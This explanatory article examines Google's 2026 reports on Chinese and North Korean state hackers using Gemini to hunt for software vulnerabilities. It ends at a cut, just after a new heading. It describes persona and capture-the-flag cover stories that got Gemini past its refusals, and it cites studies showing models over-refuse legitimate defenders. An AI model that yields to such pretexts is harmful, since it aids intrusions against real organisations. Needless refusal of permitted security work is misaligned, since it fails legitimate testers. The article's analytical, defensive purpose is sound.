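# Chinese and North Korean state hackers' use of AI to find software vulnerabilities: Google's May 2026 findings

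## What Google reported in May 2026, and the terms it uses

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini, can read program code and point out mistakes in it. This makes them useful both to people who repair software and to people who break into it. On 11 May 2026, Google published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), its unit that follows state and criminal hackers. The report describes hackers linked to the Chinese and North Korean states who were trying to use AI to find flaws that would let them break into software.

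GTIG reported cautiously that hackers linked to China and North Korea had shown "significant interest" in using AI to discover vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let someone do what the system should forbid. It attributes this interest to "several clusters of threat activity". A cluster is a set of hacking activity that appears to be the work of one team. Analysts call a cluster PRC-nexus (for the People's Republic of China) or DPRK-nexus (for the Democratic People's Republic of Korea) when they assess that the team has links to the Chinese or North Korean state.

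"Interest" here refers to effort. GTIG describes how these groups went about the work, but does not report that any of them found a new flaw with AI and then used it against anyone. The description takes up a few paragraphs of a long document that also covers AI-written malware and Russian disinformation.

The simplest approach is persona prompting. The user tells the model that it is, say, a senior security auditor and adds an innocent-sounding story, so that a question the model might otherwise refuse looks like professional work. The Chinese group UNC2814 did this with Gemini. Other hackers experimented with giving a model a large collection of old vulnerability cases, which primes it to read code more as an experienced bug hunter would. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts about known flaws. GTIG also saw hackers try out agent tools, which let a model plan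 steps, run programs and act on the results, alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems of the kind security students practise on. GTIG reasonably infers that the hackers wanted to make AI-written attack code more reliable before using it on real targets.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

An invented example may help explain several terms in this report that are easy to confuse. Suppose a small company sells Papershelf, a program that offices use to share documents over the web. When someone opens a document, Papershelf checks whether they have permission to read it, but the programmers forgot to add the same check to the preview page. Anyone who enters a document's number on that page can read the document. This mistake is the vulnerability, and it exists from the day the company ships the program, even if nobody has noticed it.

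In March a hacker notices the flaw and writes a short program that goes through the numbers and saves every preview. Her program is an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. The company still doesn't know about the flaw, so this is a zero-day. People use that word for both the unknown flaw and the exploit. The name refers to the zero days defenders have had to develop a fix, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

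In May an independent researcher finds the same flaw by chance. To show the company that it is real, he writes and sends them a proof of concept, or PoC, which is a script that fetches one harmless test document. The PoC differs from the hacker's program mainly in purpose, and a competent person could turn one into the other in an afternoon. The flaw receives a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and on 1 June the company releases a corrected version, the patch.

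Once a flaw becomes public, it is called an n-day, where n is the number of days since then. Installing the patch closes the hole. An office that could install it on 1 June but waits until September stays vulnerable all summer. It is also in one respect worse off than before, because attackers now have a public description, perhaps a published PoC, and the patch itself, which they can compare with the old version to see what changed.

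Press coverage of Google's findings blurred these stages. The Korea Herald, carrying a Yonhap news agency story, wrote that APT45 used prompts to analyse "cybersecurity blind spots". GTIG had written "CVEs", which are flaws that already have a catalogue entry. The North Korean prompts therefore come after the researcher's discovery on the Papershelf calendar, but a newspaper reader would probably place them in March.

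The report's best-known item involves criminal hackers and a zero-day. GTIG has high confidence that an AI model helped them find and exploit a way around two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and it believes its own discovery may have stopped a planned mass attack. According to Fortune, Google said it had no evidence of a tie to an adversarial government. OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, is therefore wrong to attribute the zero-day to groups from North Korea, China and Russia.

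### Why states want zero-days, and use n-days anyway

A zero-day is valuable to an intelligence service because no patch exists and defenders do not know what to look for, so even a well-defended target can be breached. A single flaw can expose every institution that runs the same product. In June 2023 Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used a flaw in one email security appliance to break into hundreds of organisations. Nearly a third were government agencies (Fortune, 2023).

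Spies also want to keep their access to a network once they have it. *'Most Prevalent' Chinese Hacking Group Targets Tech, Law Firms* (O'Neill, 2025) described a suspected Chinese group that stayed in its victims' networks for more than a year on average before being discovered. The group stole the source code of business software, among other things. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, explained that hackers can use the code to build exploits that work as a "skeleton key" to the product. A language model would plausibly save such a group the most time in searching the code for mistakes, which is slow, skilled work when there is a lot of it.

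But zero-days are expensive, and each use gives defenders a chance to notice them. After a patch comes out, each customer who installs it makes the exploit less valuable. If a target hasn't patched, an n-day gives the same access at almost no cost. It also reveals less about the attacker, because anyone could have read the same catalogue entry.

GTIG's evidence on AI includes a good deal of work on known vulnerabilities. The appendix to the May report lists hackers who used AI to research known vulnerabilities in the systems they were targeting and to obtain existing exploits. The February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), had already reported that government-backed hackers consistently used Gemini to research publicly known vulnerabilities over the previous year.

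A flaw of either kind usually gives hackers only their initial access. CP24 (2026) carried a report on a China-linked group that began, in September 2023, by exploiting vulnerabilities in servers running REDCap, a program that many nonprofits use for surveys and databases. The hackers then used their own malware to steal login credentials, and used those credentials to get into the networks they wanted. Even in a clear case of AI finding a vulnerability, hackers would therefore still have most of the operation left to do.

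### What Google can and cannot see

GTIG names three sources for the May report: Gemini, Mandiant's work for the victims of break-ins, and its own research.

Google sees hackers at work most closely through their use of Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG, 2025) described its method in an earlier paper, which covered only the Gemini web application. GTIG already tracks state hackers and their infrastructure through various technical signals, which helps it recognise their activity. Its analysts then study the prompts, partly by hand and partly with a language model.

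GTIG can see what a hacker asked, but not whether the hacker used the answer to find a real flaw. Sometimes later attacks match the prompts closely. In other cases the link is loose. In the February report, GTIG described a Chinese group, TEMP.Hex, that had used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on individuals, including people in Pakistan. GTIG saw no direct targeting as a result, though the group's campaign included similar targets in Pakistan shortly afterwards.

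Google's Gemini data has two larger gaps. GTIG can attribute prompts only to hackers it recognises, and a careful operator with a clean account may look like any computer science student. The data also excludes what the same hackers type into Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's models or models on their own machines, which could well be most of their AI use. The second gap probably widened during 2026. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that China-linked hackers were running AI on their victims' cloud computers. Hultquist told NBC that this lets them escape both the monitoring and the safeguards of commercial chatbots, according to *谷歌：中國把AI放在竊取網路上運作以躲避偵測* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

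Mandiant's investigators arrive after a break-in, so they can examine what the intruder did and often which flaw let the intruder in. But they see only the victims who noticed something and called them, and an exploit found on a server doesn't record how its author discovered the flaw. Code style can offer a hint. In the criminal case, GTIG pointed to tutorial-like explanations in the script and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. A spy could remove most of that evidence by deleting the comments.

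GTIG does not define its third source, "proactive research", but the report analyzes malware, as well as tools that hackers had taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. Such analysis can reveal the use of other companies' models, but it depends on hackers leaving material where somebody can find it. GTIG also does not say which of the three sources it used in each case, so the reader often has to guess.

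The report therefore covers only the cases that happened to be visible to Google, and their number is a poor measure of how much is going on. After the criminal case, Hultquist wrote that other AI-developed zero-days "are probably out there", as quoted in California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. He may well be right, but this is an expectation about what Google has not seen. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, and in the same document GTIG promotes Big Sleep and CodeMender, Google's AI systems for finding and repairing flaws. I would not doubt the observations themselves for that reason, but I would read adjectives such as "sophisticated" and "industrial-scale" with some caution.

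### How Google names and attributes groups

*Navigating the Trade-Offs of Cyber Attribution* (Collier and Ronis, 2023) explains how Mandiant's analysts decide who is behind an attack. They first group small traces, such as internet addresses and domain names, that seem to belong together. From each group they build a profile of the hackers' skills, habits and apparent motives. If the evidence allows, they then name a person, an organisation or a sponsoring government. Many investigations never get that far, and a company that only wants to block an attacker may not need them to.

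The label UNC, for "uncategorized", marks a cluster that analysts have not yet merged into a known group, while APT, for "advanced persistent threat", marks an established group. For example, Mandiant first published its findings on the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, in which hackers reached their victims through a software supplier, under the label UNC2452. It merged that cluster into the Russian group APT29 many months later.

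Collier and Ronis also separate confidence from specificity. Analysts can be very sure that a government sponsored an operation but much less sure which of its teams did the work. Google grades the link to a particular group on its customer platform. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* uses "confirmed" for full confidence, "suspected" for moderate or high confidence, and "possible association" for low confidence, where analysts may have found only a single overlap. GTIG does not apply this scale to the cases in the May report, although it calls one of the actors "suspected PRC-nexus".

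Habits alone are weak evidence of which group is behind an attack. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) tested whether recorded behaviour could distinguish hacking groups. It found that 64% of the groups had no unique behaviour, even after it added the vulnerabilities each group exploited and techniques from more reports. Telling a chatbot to act as a security expert is a very easy habit to copy. The attributions in the May report presumably rest on accounts and infrastructure instead, but GTIG has not published that evidence.

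Later coverage of these groups uses new names. Google had inherited overlapping labels from Mandiant and its own Threat Analysis Group, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion*. On 24 July 2026, it began replacing them with two-word names. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) uses CASTLE for China and NEPTUNE for North Korea, and keeps UNC for clusters at an early stage of investigation.

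| Earlier name | Name since July 2026 | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| APT27 | SHORE CASTLE | China |
| APT31 | TIDE CASTLE | China |
| TEMP.Hex | BASIN CASTLE | China |
| UNC2814 | DARK CASTLE | China |
| APT45 | GRASS NEPTUNE | North Korea |

Other companies use their own naming schemes. Microsoft uses Typhoon for Chinese groups and CrowdStrike uses PANDA. Translating between the schemes is not straightforward because each company sees different victims and traffic, and GTIG warns that exact matches are rarely possible.

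### What Beijing and Pyongyang have said

Neither China nor North Korea appears to have responded directly to the May report. The transcript of the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing the day after the report, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 12, 2026* (2026), contains no question about Google.

Both governments have replied to similar accusations, however. In February 2026 Google said that UNC2814 had breached at least 53 organisations in 42 countries. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said in response that China opposes hacking and rejects attempts to use cybersecurity to "smear or slander" it, according to KSL's *Google disrupts Chinese-linked hackers that attacked 53 groups globally*. When GTIG published its next AI report in September, another embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, denied the findings in similar terms,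 World Journal reported.

Chinese officials also accuse the United States in return. In March 2026, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking with leading AI companies about AI tools to search Chinese power grids and other networks for exploitable flaws. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

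North Korea's foreign ministry called American claims of a North Korean cyber threat "absurd slander" on 3 May, eight days before Google's report, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea calls US cyber threat claims a fabrication, warns of countermeasures*. The ministry objected again in August, after the United States and ten other countries had warned about North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities. A spokesperson said it was "illogical" for the country with the world's biggest cyber force to complain of threats from others, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea says US-led cyber threat warnings are bid to smear its image* (2026).

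Most of this is boilerplate, and none of it addresses the particular prompts or tools that GTIG describes. China made a stronger objection in 2025, when Liu Pengyu told O'Neill that tracing cyberattacks is technically complex and that accusers should rely on sufficient evidence. Mandiant's own analysts would agree that tracing attacks is complex. Google may have ample evidence, but outsiders cannot inspect the account data and have to take its attributions largely on trust.

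## APT31 and UNC795: Chinese groups in Google's February 2026 report

GTIG's earlier reports help show what was new in May 2026. Its *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) counted more than 20 Chinese and nine North Korean groups among Gemini's users. These groups mostly saved time on routine work such as fixing scripts, translating and looking things up, and GTIG compared the Chinese groups to IT administrators. Some hackers asked about vulnerabilities, but only "publicly reported vulnerabilities and specific CVEs", according to a GTIG statement in TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. In November 2025, GTIG highlighted new malware that calls on a language model while it runs. State hackers' use of Gemini had changed less, and GTIG still described most of it as a productivity gain. One exception was the North Korean group UNC4899, which was researching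 vulnerabilities and developing exploits. GTIG thought the group was probably preparing to attack web browsers and edge devices, the routers and firewalls that connect a network to the internet.

The February 2026 report covers the last three months of 2025. It describes two Chinese groups, APT31 and UNC795, that used Gemini in quite different ways for work closer to vulnerability hunting.

### APT31 and its American targets

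APT31 was well known long before it used Gemini. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged seven Chinese nationals with hacking as members of the group, which they linked to a provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security in Wuhan. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*, the group had targeted dissidents, politicians and dozens of companies since at least 2010, sometimes with zero-days. These are allegations, and the department believes all seven defendants live in China. NÚKIB (2025), the Czech cybersecurity agency, reported that the Czech government also blamed APT31 for attacks on a foreign ministry network since at least 2022.

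Prosecutors allege that two of the defendants researched American organisations that the group later broke into. In late 2025, APT31 was trying to get a language model to do some of this kind of research.

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that APT31 prompted Gemini to take on the persona of a cybersecurity expert. In GTIG's published sample prompt, the user claims to be a security researcher trying out Hexstrike, a tool that lets a language model operate security-testing programs. The hackers then asked Gemini to analyse several ways of attacking specific targets in the United States.

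One was remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine over a network. This is among the most serious things a vulnerability can allow. The hackers also asked how to get past web application firewalls, which block requests to a website that resemble known attacks. An attacker therefore tries to disguise a request until it gets through.

Finally, they wanted help with the results of SQL injection tests. SQL is a language for giving instructions to databases. If a website passes a visitor's search text straight to its database, the visitor can type an SQL instruction instead and perhaps read the whole customer list. The mention of test results suggests that somebody had already sent trial attacks to a website, but GTIG does not say who ran them or what they found. Gemini was supposed to use this material to plan what to test next against each target.

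APT31 started from its victims and looked for weaknesses in their systems, whereas the hacker in the Papershelf example started from a product, and her exploit worked against every office that used it. The weaknesses APT31 looked for might be n-days that the victim had not patched, or mistakes in an organisation's own website, which exist nowhere else and would probably never receive a CVE number. Either kind is useful to a spy who wants to get into one particular network, but even complete success would be little evidence that AI can find zero-days in widely used software.

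GTIG did not name the targets or report that APT31 broke into any of them. Still, a few days after the report came out, Hultquist (2026) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a Google newsletter, that experiments like APT31's were among "the most concerning developments" his team had seen. He said the group was using agentic capabilities to automate reconnaissance and scale up its operations.

The published evidence for this is thin. GTIG mentions a trial of Hexstrike "in one case" and doesn't make clear how much the model did by itself. Gemini may have acted as an agent, choosing and running its own scans against American organisations, which would be a considerable step. Or the hackers may have run the scans themselves and pasted the results into a chat window, using Gemini for the kind of help a knowledgeable colleague could give.

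### Why the request looks like an ordinary security test

Many organisations hire outside penetration testers to look for ways into their systems and report what they find, so the organisation can fix the weaknesses. Suppose a hospital hires one. She tries Hexstrike because other testers have recommended it, runs SQL injection tests on the appointments page, and asks Gemini what the results mean. When the hospital's firewall blocks her, she asks Gemini how an attacker might get around it, then asks for a plan for the next day's tests.

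Her prompts could be identical to APT31's, since they would also name a real American organisation and ask for ways past its defences. Her work is legal because the hospital has given permission, but the model has no good way to check this, as a contract pasted into the chat could be forged by a spy.

The November 2025 report describes a China-linked hacker who asked Gemini to identify vulnerabilities on a system the hacker had already compromised. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. When the hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which players break into practice systems, Gemini gave information that could have helped to exploit the compromised system. The hacker kept using this story for several weeks, according to Joyce (2025) in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. GTIG pointed out that the same questions would have been harmless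 from a real competitor.

By February 2026 Google believed that such stories were becoming less effective. Steve Miller, GTIG's lead on AI threats, told The Hacker News (2026) that Gemini was getting better at recognising "persona-based tricks". He also said that hackers' experiments with new ways around the safeguards were "not always successful", which implies that some were. It is hard to tell whether APT31's attempts succeeded, because GTIG says in general terms that the hackers' coding and tool-building work set off Gemini's safety responses but does not separate the APT31 requests Gemini refused from those it answered.

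Stricter refusals would not fully solve the problem, because they would also turn away the hospital's tester. Google can tell the hackers from the tester when it recognises an account as belonging to hackers it tracks, but often only after the hackers have received some answers.

### UNC795 and the code auditing tool

GTIG places UNC795 in China but says very little else about who the group is. It reports that UNC795 used Gemini several days a week, at every stage of its operations, to fix its code, do research and build tools for break-ins. CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* mistakenly attributes this pattern to a North Korean group.

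Some of the requests set off Gemini's safety systems, and GTIG says Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create things that broke Google's rules. The Hacker News adds that UNC795 used Gemini in developing web shells, as well as scanners for web servers that run PHP, a common programming language for websites. A web shell is a small program that an intruder leaves on a server so they can send it commands later. Neither account makes clear how much of this code Gemini wrote.

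UNC795 kept using Gemini despite the refusals, so the group evidently still found it useful. Most of a hacker's programming is not malicious in itself. A script that sorts files or connects to a database looks much the same whoever wrote it. Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget in January 2025 that hackers can get a great deal of useful code from a model without asking for anything it would refuse.

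UNC795 also used Gemini to work on an "AI-integrated code auditing capability". A code auditing tool lists possible vulnerabilities in a program's code. Security teams used such tools long before language models. A traditional scanner looks for patterns its makers defined in advance, such as text from a web form that goes directly into a database instruction. Fuzzing, another established method, feeds a program large amounts of odd input to see if it crashes.

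Both methods would probably miss the flaw in Papershelf, because the preview page doesn't crash and contains no suspicious instruction. Noticing the missing permission check requires understanding what the page is for and why it needs one. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) said in its May report that language models are increasingly good at working out what a programmer intended and noticing where the code contradicts it. GTIG added that even the best models struggle with the complicated permission rules of large business systems, so an example as simple as Papershelf somewhat overstates their ability.

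A tool built around a model might divide the program into pieces that the model can handle and send each piece with a question, such as whether someone could reach this function without logging in. Because models report many flaws that do not exist, the tool would then prompt the model to look for reasons why each suspected flaw might be a false alarm. A person would test the remaining ones. In a more agentic version, the model chooses which files to open next and runs some of the tests itself.

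The main advantage of a working tool over a chat window is that it can repeat the analysis many times. A hacker who pastes one function into a chat window gets an opinion on only that function, but with a tool can check an entire product overnight and again whenever a new version comes out. The code might be open source, or the group might have already stolen it from a software company.

UNC795's project is therefore the closest forerunner in the February report to the May findings. A tool like this can look for flaws that have no CVE entry yet, as UNC2814 also tried to do when it asked Gemini to audit router software. Questions about known CVEs can only lead to n-days.

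It is much less certain that UNC795 succeeded. GTIG writes in one place that the group used Gemini "to create" the tool and in another that hackers were "attempting to create" one. It does not say whose code the tool was meant to examine, and it reports no vulnerabilities found with it. The PHP scanners make web applications a plausible target, but this is a guess. UNC795 could even have wanted to check its own malware for mistakes. GTIG says only that the project "likely" shows an interest in agentic tools that would support break-ins.

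It is also unclear whether Gemini had any reason to refuse this part of the work. Software companies want code auditing tools to repair their products, and Google builds AI systems for the same purpose. A request for help with such a tool would normally come from a programmer with good intentions.

### North Korea's UNC2970

UNC2970, the North Korean group in GTIG's February report, instead used Gemini to gather information on major defence and cybersecurity companies, including their technical jobs and what those jobs paid. The group specialises in posing as corporate recruiters to reach people in the defence industry, and knowing the right job title and a realistic salary makes the pose more convincing. The Hacker News notes that UNC2970 overlaps with Lazarus Group, a widely used name for North Korean state hackers, and is best known for a long campaign of fake job offers.

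These prompts were about people, and GTIG does not report that UNC2970 used Gemini to look for software flaws. They are therefore a poor precedent for the thousands of prompts about vulnerabilities that the May report attributes to APT45. UNC4899's 2025 research on exploits is a better one. Hultquist told The Record, in *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*, that North Korea and Iran had taken up AI early to improve their deception of people, while Chinese hackers were developing a variety of uses for agents.

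### Google's judgement and its response

GTIG concluded in February that it had not yet seen state hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". In the same summary, it called language models "essential tools" for government-backed hackers, who used them to do technical research, choose targets and write deceptive emails. These uses can save a group many hours a week without giving it any new abilities.

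The judgement also depends on what GTIG could observe. CyberScoop noted that no state group in the report had automated large parts of an attack with Gemini, whereas Anthropic had found a Chinese campaign that did so with Claude the year before. Hultquist suggested that spies might hold back because agents, though they work fast and at scale, may make an operation easier to detect. But by October 2026 a China-linked group was using AI agents against more than 200 organisations, according to CrowdStrike research reported in Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), so the February judgement is best read as a description of late 2025.

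Google disabled the accounts and other assets it connected to APT31, UNC795 and UNC2970. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, also used the cases to improve Gemini and its classifiers, which screen for signs of misuse. GTIG says these changes enable the model to refuse this kind of help in future, but it published no figures on how often the new safeguards work or how often they block legitimate testers.

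Closing an account interrupts a group's work, but the group keeps its skills and targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* pointed out in November 2026 that hackers can also download Chinese open-weight models and run them without the guardrails of commercial services. If UNC795 moved its code auditing project to such a model, Gemini's refusals would no longer hinder the work.

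## UNC2814: asking Gemini to audit router firmware

In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described UNC2814 using Gemini to look for vulnerabilities in TP-Link router firmware and in programs that use OFTP, a system for sending business files. GTIG gave no such detail about the code UNC795 wanted to examine with its auditing tool. Google had shut down one of UNC2814's spying campaigns in February.

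### A decade of spying on phone companies

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (25 February 2026) describes UNC2814 as a suspected PRC-nexus group that GTIG has tracked since 2017. The group is also called Gallium, according to Decipher's *Google Disrupts ‘Prolific, Elusive’ China-Linked Actor* (2026). It spies mainly on governments and telecommunications companies in Africa, Asia and the Americas. Besides the 53 confirmed victims in 42 countries, GTIG suspected infections in at least 20 more.

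The investigation sped up when Mandiant's monitoring flagged a suspicious program on a customer's server. The program was GRIDTIDE, a backdoor (malware that lets an intruder control a machine remotely). It read its commands from a Google Sheets spreadsheet, checking cell A1 every second and slowing to once every five to ten minutes after 120 checks without a command. It ran each command it found and wrote the result back into the sheet. Someone watching the network would have seen only traffic to a popular Google product.

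UNC2814 had put the backdoor on a machine that held people's names, phone numbers, dates of birth, and voter and national ID numbers. GTIG thinks the group wanted to identify and track particular people. Other Chinese groups have stolen call records and text messages from phone companies for this purpose, but GTIG did not directly see UNC2814 take any such data.

Google and its partners closed the group's cloud projects and accounts and disabled its known infrastructure. They expected the hackers to work hard to rebuild. The router research might have been part of that effort, since in May GTIG called it recent. But GTIG gives no dates for the prompts and doesn't connect them to the February campaign.

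GTIG could not determine how the hackers first got into the GRIDTIDE victims' networks. They had often exploited web servers and systems at the edge of a network, so a new router flaw would fit their usual methods. But AI can't explain much of their earlier success, because configuration data from the Mandiant case suggests that UNC2814 had been using the same VPN infrastructure since July 2018, years before Gemini existed.

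### What the group asked for

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), UNC2814 used invented scenarios and told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in C/C++ binary security. APT31 had used a similar pretext a few months earlier. GTIG prints one sample prompt, in which the user tells the model to act as a network security expert specialising in routers. The user says they have extracted a device's file system and are auditing it for "pre-authentication remote code execution". GTIG doesn't state that UNC2814 wrote this prompt, but it comes straight after the passage on the group and closely matches that description.

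Firmware is the software built into a device. In a router, it usually includes a small operating system, the web page where the owner changes the settings, and the programs that handle network traffic. Manufacturers often publish firmware as a single file so that owners can install updates. A researcher can download that file, sometimes without owning the router. If the manufacturer doesn't publish it, she may have to read the firmware off the device's memory chip. Unpacking the firmware into ordinary folders is called extracting the file system.

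Auditing it means searching those folders for mistakes. Some files are readable scripts, but the more important programs are often binaries, which the manufacturer has translated from a language such as C or C++ into instructions for the processor. This translation removes the programmers' comments and most of the names they chose. A tool called a decompiler can reconstruct a rough version of the code, but what the programmer called "password_length" might come back as "v12". A language model can read such code much faster than an experienced person and suggest what each part probably does, which is presumably why UNC2814 wanted an expert in binaries.

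A pre-authentication flaw is one that an attacker can use before logging in. For example, many routers have a diagnostic page that checks whether a website is reachable. If the page was carelessly programmed, a visitor might be able to type an extra command after the website's address, and the router would run it. If the page also doesn't require a login, anyone who can reach it can take over the router, and the same trick works on every router with that firmware. The criminals' zero-day in the May report was less powerful in this respect because it required a valid username and password.

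### Why routers and file-transfer systems are useful to spies

A router handles all the traffic between a network and the internet. It seldom runs security software, and many owners never update it. A spy who controls one can try to reach the computers behind it or use it as a relay to hide the source of an attack on someone else.

The May report has an example of the second use. APT27, another Chinese group, used Gemini to speed up developing a program for managing a fleet of devices, which GTIG believes were probably relays. The program passed connections through three devices in a row, and the devices it supported included routers and mobile Wi-Fi units. A victim who traced such a connection would find an ordinary household's internet address.

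TP-Link sells many routers for homes and small offices, so UNC2814 may have wanted to use them as relays at least as much as to break into a ministry or a phone company. GTIG doesn't say which models the hackers were studying, so it is hard to infer more.

The European car industry introduced OFTP (Odette File Transfer Protocol) in 1986 so that manufacturers and their suppliers could exchange orders, invoices and other documents automatically. A later version works over the internet with encryption, and companies also use it to send engineering drawings. Several software companies sell programs that implement the protocol, and a mistake in one may not exist in the others. GTIG does not name the implementations that interested UNC2814.

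An OFTP server is an attractive target because it holds documents from many companies and has to accept outside connections. But UNC2814 is known for spying on governments and phone companies, so its interest in OFTP is odd. The hackers may have been targeting a manufacturer, or may have found an OFTP server in a network they had already entered.

### Does an expert persona improve the answer?

A language model writes text that plausibly continues its input. A senior auditor's code review tends to discuss memory errors and missing checks, while a reply to a confused customer with the same router tends to explain how to reset the password. Giving the model an auditor persona makes the first kind of answer more likely, but it doesn't add knowledge the model lacks.

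Researchers have found that expert personas have mixed effects on accuracy. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks involving facts, logic and mathematics. An expert persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Giving the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered their scores by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

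Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) got less encouraging results in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. Coding scores also fell, by 0.65 on a ten-point scale, although the personas improved the style and format of other answers. The researchers suspect that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions and recall facts less well. But models trained to reason before answering did better at coding with any persona, even an irrelevant one, apparently because a longer prompt strengthened their reasoning. All the models tested were small, and Gemini may well respond differently.

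Neither study involved looking for vulnerabilities. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, came closer to UNC2814's task. They had four models examine about 150 files from a real web service whose flaws were not yet public. One prompt simply asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in a file. The other gave it a role, a table of vulnerability types, and guidance on avoiding false alarms. The researchers ran each version twice and averaged the results:

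| Model | Confirmed flaws, simple prompt | Confirmed flaws, detailed prompt | False reports, simple prompt | False reports, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 13.3% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 32.3% | 20.8% |

GLM-5.1 found more than twice as many flaws with the detailed prompt, though a larger share of its reports were wrong. GPT-5.5 gained only about 8%, which could be chance, since a model's results sometimes differed by a third between two identical runs. Galea Curmi and Wilde did not test the role separately from the rest of the prompt, but the list of things to look for probably helped more than the role.

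The same may be true of the hackers' prompts. The sample that GTIG published specifies the type of device and the type of flaw, which narrows the model's search with or without a persona. UNC2814's use of a persona is therefore poor evidence of special skill in using AI. People have been sharing "act as an expert" prompts online since at least 2023.

The other possible benefit is a lower chance of refusal. Hu and colleagues showed that a persona can change how often a model refuses, though telling a model to act as a safety monitor increased the share of attacks it refused in one test, from 53.2% to 70.9%. They did not try a security auditor persona. GTIG calls UNC2814's technique a form of jailbreaking, so it evidently thinks the hackers were trying to get past Gemini's safeguards.

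### Why the request is hard to judge

As with APT31's prompts, an honest researcher could have sent the same request. She might buy a TP-Link router, unpack its firmware and ask Gemini to find flaws that can be exploited without a password, so that she can report them to the manufacturer. Because she owns the device, she would have no contract to show, unlike the hospital's penetration tester. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a patch or an attack.

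Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from the request alone. They gave three leading models the same task, stealing passwords from cloud storage, with two different introductions. All three refused one version and complied with the other. The researchers would prefer models to ignore the introduction and judge the technical content, including how much of an attack the answer would complete. In their examples, scanning code for common flaws contributes little, writing an exploit contributes much more, and finding victims and running the exploit against them nearly completes the attack.

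By that measure, a request to audit firmware would look fairly harmless, even from UNC2814. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can divide an operation into small requests that each seem acceptable, so a provider also needs to watch for patterns across many prompts.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) measured how often models refuse honest users. Its 2,390 prompts came from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which students said they were authorised or taking part in the competition, and 11.6% of the others. Removing those words from the same prompts lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often claim permission. A cover story might therefore sometimes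 have made Gemini more likely to refuse UNC2814's requests, although telling a model that it is an expert is not quite the same as claiming permission.

AI companies have begun to check the person as well as the prompt. OpenAI asks applicants for identification and a professional reason before it lets them use its most capable models for such work, according to its *Request Daybreak Access* page. It does not expect this to stop all misuse. Google has a similar scheme for selected customers, government agencies and security companies. Members may do reverse engineering, which includes taking firmware apart to see how it works, only for defence or academic research, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page. Such schemes may help a researcher at a large security company, but someone working alone at home probably has to use the ordinary version of Gemini, and Google still has to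 decide how that version should answer them.

### What Google does not say about the results

GTIG does not report whether Gemini refused UNC2814's requests, gave general advice, or analysed decompiled code in detail. Google says it disables malicious accounts, but not whether it disabled these before the hackers got useful answers. It also does not say how many prompts they sent, so the work could have taken an afternoon or several months.

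GTIG also doesn't say whether the group found a flaw in a TP-Link router or an OFTP program, or used one against anyone. In the criminal case, GTIG reported the zero-day to the software's maker. It doesn't mention contacting TP-Link or an OFTP vendor, which suggests that Google did not know of a specific new flaw to report. This is only weak evidence that none existed, because the hackers could have tested Gemini's suggestions on their own router, where Google couldn't see the results.

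## The wooyun-legacy plugin and its 88,636 vulnerability records

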